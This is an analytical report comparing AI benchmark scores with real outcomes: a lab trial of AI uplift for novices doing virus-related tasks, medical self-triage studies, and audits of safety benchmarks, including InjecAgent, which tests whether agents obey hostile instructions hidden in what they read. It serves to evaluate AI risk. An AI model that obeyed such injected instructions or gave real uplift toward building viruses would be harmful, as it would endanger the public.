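*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.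 The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The tasks represented skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants worked with a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

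| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

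Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that combined the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value is in that range.) The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 percent. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the 1.42 estimate is for a single task, not the whole sequence. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

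### What the low completion rates rule out

When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The results rule out an effect that large under the conditions of the trial. Even if the true success rate with AI were 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million.

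The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would raise the rate to about 17 percent.

Detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent with 90 percent probability would take about 425 people per group. A doubling could matter for biosecurity, since even a low success rate is dangerous if enough people try. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

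The AI group also made more progress before getting stuck. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent comparisons, because the same people are counted at every step and anyone who fails early cannot reach the later steps. But it suggests that AI helped people get started.

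Progress through the steps is itself a surrogate for finishing the task, and it was misleading for DNA assembly. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last, which was the only one that counted as success, so a trial that stopped at the second-to-last step would have shown a benefit from AI.

### A larger effect on written tasks

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported much greater uplift on computer-based work. Fifty-seven novices attempted questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

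Novices' accuracy rose from 5 percent without AI to 17 percent with it, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test alone, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, better than the experts' 22.2 percent.

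The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants had backgrounds such as English and philosophy. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so the tasks they did with AI were not chosen at random. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically completed one task each, either with or without AI. The effect is large enough that these weaknesses probably do not explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

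AI provided no uplift on one benchmark, a long virology design problem. Participants with AI scored 53 percent and those without it scored 58 percent. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the AI's advantage, which was finding the right information. If so, uplift depends on the control group's resources as well as on the model.

Novices with AI also often did worse than the models alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, AI models alone scored 49 percent, while novices who could consult AI scored 25 percent. A model's score can therefore overstate how well a person using the model does, even on the same written test.

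### Why good answers did not lead to success

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may exaggerate how useful a model is to beginners because the questions are written by experts, who know which details to include and can spot a bad answer. The AI group often received wrong information when assembling DNA, the task that required the most analysis of genetic sequences. The AI group also requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

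Participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so there is no clear evidence that heavier use would have helped.

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND published a closer look at the AI group's conversations and notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, focus on a planning decision in the DNA task that needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 participants as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them went on to succeed. That looked like a failure of hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials as well as the right ones, and their notebooks showed what they actually used:

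| AI group, DNA task | Participants |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded, compared with 21 percent under the original count. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have given everyone a 41 percent chance. But some failures came from planning mistakes, which a written test could in principle detect.

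Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift. As of early November 2026, no research group appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial of 2026 models, so how much the better advice would help is unknown.

### One pair of effects

The results so far cover three measurements, each closer to the harm than the last.

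| Measurement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, Virology Capabilities Test | 22% (experts) | 55 to 61% (latest models) |
| Novices' answers, same test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Novices who completed the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Harm from a deliberate or accidental outbreak | no data | no data |

Uplift on written tasks is an intermediate endpoint. Unlike a model's score, it involves real people, but it does not measure their hands-on skill. The laboratory trial measures something closer to the harm but still leaves out much of what an attacker would need. Participants did not want to hurt anyone, and they did not have to buy equipment, obtain materials, or combine the tasks into one continuous project.

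*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers from the two studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and assignment methods, which could explain the contrast instead.

A rough calculation shows how little we can learn from the two studies about the link between written and physical uplift. The log odds ratios are about 1.43 for the written result and −0.25 for the laboratory result. If we treat the studies as a single trial, with these as the effects on S and T, the relative effect (the effect on T for each unit of effect on S) is −0.25/1.43 = −0.17. The laboratory odds ratio has a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 3.0. Even ignoring the uncertainty in the written result, the relative effect could be anywhere from about −1.1,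 where written uplift predicts a serious loss in the laboratory, to 0.8, where most of the uplift carries over.

A larger trial would narrow that range but would still provide only one pair of effects, which is not enough to estimate a trial-level R². The other public laboratory studies are pilots, including *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which compared AI with internet access among staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Hong and colleagues, the earlier pilots had ten or fewer participants. They also used different tasks, so they would add very noisy points at best.

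Developers have tried to make benchmarks more realistic. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that require using software and working through several steps, because question-and-answer scores do not show whether a model can do this. Leading models match or exceed experts on these tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI published a benchmark of 100 routine problems in interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that real experiments produce ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which earlier benchmarks may leave out. Such tests probably resemble the true endpoint more closely, but this resemblance is an argument from plausibility, the lowest level in the framework agencies use to assess drug surrogates.

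The link between benchmark scores and laboratory performance could also change as laboratories automate. In the *ABC-Bench* study, a model wrote a protocol and ran it on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. If robots take over more of the manual work, a beginner's lack of skill will matter less, and the same benchmark score could correspond to much greater uplift.

### Forecasts in place of data

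The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median forecasts with the outcome:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
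|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected AI to help more than it did. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because they underestimated how hard their work is for beginners, but there were only 17 of them and the difference between groups could be due to chance.

The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both before and after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. This shift seems about right, because the trial ruled out a large effect but tested models that would be out of date by 2028.

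Parry and colleagues then asked for forecasts based on hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded, the median forecast of outbreak risk would be 0.7 percent. If half of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent. Like the fitted line in a cancer meta-analysis, these forecasts convert an effect on S into a predicted effect on T, but they are based entirely on opinions rather than on deaths in past trials.

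An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), applied the same approach to benchmark scores, questioning 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

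Taken at face value, the experts' answers meant that the risk had already increased fivefold, to 1.5 percent. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters later, after o3 had reached that level, the median estimate was again 0.3 percent. The surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so the answers don't necessarily contradict each other, but it is hard to know how seriously to take the 1.5 percent. That estimate, which was based on a written test score, is also slightly higher than the 1.3 percent that the later group gave for an extraordinary laboratory result, a trial in which half of the participants completed the tasks.

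Expert judgement can include things that no trial has measured, such as how many people would attempt an attack and whether suppliers would stop them. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With stronger safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, that estimate fell to 0.4 percent. By these estimates, the same laboratory uplift could be about three times as dangerous in one regulatory setting as in another, so a surrogate validated in one might not work in the other.

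The forecasts of the trial's results proved too high. The forecasts of outbreak risk are almost impossible to check, because a risk of 0.3 percent a year means one outbreak every 333 years on average, and 0.2 percent means one every 500. The estimates were closer together after the second survey. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so their closer agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy.

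The median forecaster expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those predictions would be easy to test. If 2026 models help far more than predicted, forecasters will have underestimated the effect of AI after overestimating it last time, and their risk estimates will deserve even less weight.

### A trial every six months

In a post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who worked on the trial proposes running such trials about twice a year. Developers would still test each new model with benchmarks, and the trials would check whether the benchmarks still predicted uplift. He does not think a trial for every release is feasible, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running.

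Cost is less of an obstacle to such trials than it might seem. The trial cost $1.9 million, while he estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark cheaply on new models, but it becomes much less useful for ruling out danger once models beat the experts, which now tends to happen within months. He considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year.

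Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use an extra model adds little to the total. But if everyone in the AI group can use every model, the trial still estimates only one effect. To learn whether higher-scoring models provide more uplift, researchers would have to randomize people to different models, and each group would need to be large enough to measure a small success rate.

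The plan also assumes that developers can respond if a trial finds dangerous uplift. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The post therefore limits the proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible, and only where a few months of extra risk would be tolerable. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters probably took months to develop.

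Even a well-run trial may understate what a model can do in the real world. Participants may be slow to learn how to use AI, other companies may later build tools that make the same model more helpful, and someone planning an attack could spend longer than eight weeks on it. A benchmark that correctly predicted these trials' results could therefore still underestimate the danger. The post adds that researchers do not yet know whether trials understate or overstate real effects, and have yet to run the harder studies of whether AI helps teams of experts.

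At two trials a year, researchers would need five years to collect ten pairs of effects and would spend about $19 million if prices stayed the same. The AI industry could afford that, but the first pairs would come from models that were five years old by the end, and the researchers would have to argue that those models belonged to the same class as the new ones.

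## Medical questions: AI test scores compared with patients' decisions

AI models can pass medical licensing exams, and many people now ask them about symptoms. In a poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a doctor.

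Patients' medical decisions are easier to study than virology because volunteers can safely work through a written case at home. An Oxford-led team ran a randomized study of this kind and checked whether exam questions or simulated patients would have predicted the results.

### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults in 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, and released their first results as a preprint in 2025. Each participant read a description of an illness as though it were their own. They then chose the care they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

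Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer to the second question counted as correct if it named at least one of those conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

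| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group (estimated) | at most 48% | about 43% |

The control figures are estimates based on the published odds ratio and the overall average. People in the control group had 1.76 times the other participants' odds of naming a relevant condition (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. With 600 answers per group, the study had about a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

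We can treat this as one pair of effects, as with the virology studies. The models outscored the control group by at least 45 points at naming conditions, but giving people the models lowered their success rate by about 13 points. Anyone who had used the models' scores to predict uplift would have got the direction wrong. The models led by about 13 points at choosing the level of care, and access to them made almost no difference to people's success rate.

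The participants were paid volunteers imagining an illness, so their answers are also a stand-in for what sick people would do. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully or be too frightened to read the reply carefully.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

MedQA is a widely used benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the model's exam accuracy with the accuracy of the people who had used it. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations, and higher than their score for choosing the level of care in 26. In several combinations, the model scored above 80 percent and its users below 20 percent.

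Exam scores could be too high throughout and still track how well users do, so that gap alone does not make the exam a bad proxy. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, which is more worrying. But noise may be hiding part of any relationship, because some scenarios had very few matching exam questions. Tinnitus had only six, and a model that truly gets 80 percent of such questions right would have a standard error of 16 points on a set that small.

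The researchers simulated patients by instructing GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, consult one of the three models and then answer the same two questions. They ran each combination of model and medical scenario ten times. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3 percent of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their answers also varied too little, with either all ten or none choosing the right level of care in 26 of the 30 combinations.

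The simulations only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Real users' accuracy in choosing a level of care averaged 20 to 33 percentage points higher, depending on the model, in scenarios where every simulated patient chose correctly than in scenarios where every simulated patient chose wrongly. For naming conditions, the accuracy of simulated patients was unrelated to that of real users.

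All these comparisons are between scenarios. A developer choosing a model needs to know whether the one with the better score also helps people more. That is a trial-level question, and the study has only three models. With three data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant. The models' users also performed too similarly for a good test. Alone, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 64.7 percent of the time and Llama 3 only 48.8 percent, but the published test statistics imply that the users of every model were within about two points of the control group. So GPT-4o's 16-point advantage largely disappeared when people used the models. Three models are too few to show whether a bigger advantage would also disappear.

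### What users left out and what they failed to take up

The transcripts show two separate losses between the models' knowledge and the participants' answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in the user's answer, on average (95% interval) | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.43 |

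Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but a model's rank at one stage did not predict its rank at the next.

The first loss came mainly from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a doctor has to draw the information out of the patient. Benchmarks start after someone has already turned a vague worry into a clear case, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the preformulation gap.

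Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) describes two participants who were given the same scenario, a bleed on the brain. One reported the "worst headache ever" and got the correct advice, which was to go to hospital. The other reported a "terrible" headache and got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct. Users were therefore hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

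### Checking benchmarks against health records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, propose validating medical benchmarks against hospital records. (Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.) To demonstrate the idea with MedQA, they matched each question to ten real patients whose doctors' notes contained the drug or diagnosis that was the correct answer. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the patients' cases.

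| Model | Exam questions | Matched patients | Matched patients, after a right exam answer | Matched patients, after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

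The last column is not in the paper, but it can be calculated from the others if every question counts equally. Alaa and colleagues compare the fourth column with the third, find little improvement, and conclude that a right exam answer does not strongly predict success with real cases. That comparison understates the link, because the third column already includes the questions the model got right. In the last two columns, four of the seven models were at least two and a half times as accurate on matched patients after a right exam answer as after a wrong one.

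Across models, however, the correlation between exam accuracy and accuracy on patients is −0.06. GPT-4 had the second-highest exam score and the second-lowest score on patients, perhaps partly because it often gave no answer about real notes. Without GPT-4, the correlation is still only 0.18. A benchmark may therefore indicate which topics a model knows but not which model to choose, much as a surrogate can have a strong individual-level association and a weak trial-level one. Seven models are too few to be sure, since the 95 percent interval for the correlation across all seven runs from about −0.78 to 0.72.

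Hospitals could run such checks themselves and publish only the results, which would protect patients' privacy. But two patients with the same diagnosis can have very different notes, and a model that disagrees with the doctor's note is not necessarily wrong. More importantly, no patient talks to the model, so these checks would have missed both losses in the Oxford study.

### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

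*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, May 2026) proposes sorting the reasons for such gaps into two types of failed assumption. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that users supply all the relevant facts in one message. Researchers can test these by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, for example that users follow the advice or that following it improves their health. Researchers can test these only with data on people's decisions or health.

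Raman and colleagues applied this split to the Oxford study by relaxing one assumption at a time:

| Test condition | Relevant condition identified | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | |
| Patients' own description, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' own description, full conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients' final answers | 34% | 30 points |

Task assumptions account for 31 points of the drop and outcome assumptions for 30. Raman and colleagues infer that a better benchmark could address only about half the gap. They acknowledge that the figures come from a single study and that the sizes of the two task components depend on the order of the steps. The "outcome" here is only what participants wrote down, so the table leaves out any further loss between a good decision and better health.

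They suggest that benchmark designers publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form listing who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the necessary information, whether the test allows follow-up messages, who makes the final decision and what the score measures. A hospital would compare the card with its own plans, then collect some real conversations and test the task assumptions. Once the drop in performance was small enough, it would run behavioural studies or randomized trials to test the most important outcome assumptions.

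This would at least stop people from overlooking the assumptions. But Raman and colleagues think a few samples would be enough to test the task assumptions, and a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Tests of Prentice's independence condition have the same problem. The procedure also covers only one model in one setting, so a hospital that switched models would have to repeat it or assume that users would behave the same way with the new model.

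### Newer models and trials with real patients

The Oxford team tested models from 2024, and newer ones score higher on exams. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini answered 97.4 percent of MedQA questions correctly in a recent comparison. A score that high leaves little room for later models to differ. But Gemini trailed OpenAI's GPT by almost nine points on open-ended medical conversations, so the choice of benchmark affects which model looks best.

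Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. One of the team's doctors writes in *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* (Business Standard) that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

Artificial tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) disputes a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. In that study, the chatbot had to choose one of four options and could not ask questions, restrictions that don't apply in ordinary use.

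A better interface might reduce the first loss. Google's AMIE chatbot interviews patients about their symptoms and medical history instead of relying on them to know what matters. In a study of 98 clinic patients, supervising clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. But the study assessed safety and acceptability, not whether patients' health improved.

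Few researchers have measured chatbots' effects on health. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* finds that most studies of chatbots as a source of health information assess the chatbot's text or users' opinions of it. One chatbot showed no benefit for anxiety or depression around the time of childbirth (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*).

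The largest relevant trial tested a tool for clinicians, not patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI system that checked their notes. The system ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

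In the new trial, experts again preferred the work of clinicians with AI, whose treatment plans had 1.71 times the odds of being judged appropriate. The true endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics had very different numbers of patients in the two groups. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group.

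As in the Oxford study, people often did not act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious warnings and rated 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23 percent.

The trial was too small to settle whether better notes lead to fewer treatment failures. If AI cuts the odds of failure by 23 percent, researchers would need about 18,000 patients per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect, and more after accounting for each clinician treating many patients. Agweyu and colleagues had about 4,700 per group.

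Laboratory tests are a quicker check than counting treatment failures. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used them at two Nigerian clinics, where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after AI feedback. According to Raman and colleagues' summary, the AI-assisted notes got more favourable ratings, but AI did not help health workers direct tests for conditions such as malaria to the patients who needed them.

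## Safety benchmarks: scores compared with recorded harm

Some benchmarks are meant to measure safety by testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, or whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) behaves safely while it works. The virology and medical studies compared scores with what people achieved, but nobody appears to have published data showing the change in safety score and the change in recorded harm for each of a set of models or safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how systems behave in the real world.

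### What safety benchmarks measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, first published in January 2026 and later revised, reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 143 (68 percent) rely on single-turn tests, which end after the model answers one message. Users can rephrase a refused request or work towards it over several messages. The main or only result of 166 benchmarks (79 percent) is a pass rate, so a trivial failure can count as much as a dangerous one. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

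The reviewers found that few safety benchmarks include any attempt to calibrate scores against known quantities, as thermometer makers do with the freezing point of water. Most use an automated judge's labels as the ground truth, and the reviewers argue that such scores cannot track real harm unless they are calibrated against outcomes in the field. For example, if a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily encounter half as much harm.

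As a partial remedy, the reviewers suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 5 in 10,000 requests concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 involved hate or toxicity. The expected rates of harmful replies are then about 1.1 per 100,000 requests for self-harm and 6.9 for hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

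Potential harm also depends on the number of users. In the reviewers' own test of mental-health conversations with teenagers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a good reply 12.5 percent of the time in cases involving a suicide attempt. The estimated potential harm was still about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Both calculations estimate how often people receive bad replies, without using data on what happened to those people afterwards.

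### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

Comparing benchmarks with one another is much easier than comparing them with recorded harm, because researchers only need to run the same models on each benchmark. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 about safety and 17 about capabilities such as reasoning. They grouped the benchmarks by stated aim and dropped eight that did not rank models reliably. For each pair of the remaining benchmarks, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

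Capability benchmarks with the same aim agreed consistently, but among benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared aim did, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14 in a regression on both. When benchmarks were divided only into those scored by an AI judge and all others, a shared aim no longer predicted higher agreement.

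One popular bias benchmark, BBQ, may partly measure reasoning. It asks about ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A prejudiced model can get this wrong, but so can one that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than the other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, that score is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

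*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examined whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could replace one safety score with another. The audit covered up to 22 models on four benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can correctly label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models had scores on the fourth, AgentDojo. Eighteen had scores on the other three, and the scores of four of them show how much the rankings differ. Higher is safer in every column.

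| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognized | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models (0.89) and the worst R-Judge score. It also had one of the lowest GPQA scores, at 30 percent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so part of the model's AgentHarm score may come from failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them.

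Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between these R-Judge and AgentHarm scores was 0.02. It had been −0.64 for the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 would give a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

On R-Judge's headline score, F1, a program that always answers "unsafe" beats five of the 21 real models. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The program catches every unsafe record, and 52.7 percent of its warnings are correct because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

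The closest agreement was between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when users try known tricks. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Some agreement is unsurprising because both tests score this kind of compliance. Wang and colleagues state that none of the outside measures they used estimates harm in deployment.

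HELM Safety is a public leaderboard that includes four sets of harmful prompts. Three of these no longer separate models, with average pass rates of 92 to 94 percent. The fourth, HarmBench, has an average pass rate of 67 percent, so the October audit, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), focused on it. The audit used psychometric methods, like those used to check exams, to analyse how 81 models responded to 398 HarmBench prompts.

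A single number for each AI model predicted its passes and failures less well than several numbers did, which suggests that the responses did not reflect one general tendency to refuse. The best statistical model with one number per AI model assigned held-out results an average probability of about 72 percent (a geometric mean, calculated from the published log-loss). The average rose to 77 percent with separate numbers for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Copyright probably accounts for much of the gap, because without those prompts, separating the other two types raised the average by only about one percentage point. Whether a model reproduces copyrighted text depends largely on what it memorized in training.

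Because of this, two models with the same total score can differ widely on the prompts that aren't about copyright. Suppose two models each pass 300 of the 398 prompts. The first passes 50 of the 100 copyright prompts and 250 of the other 298, which cover topics such as cybercrime and weapons. The second passes 95 of the copyright prompts and 205 of the others. The second model then fails 93 of the non-copyright prompts, nearly twice as many as the first model's 48.

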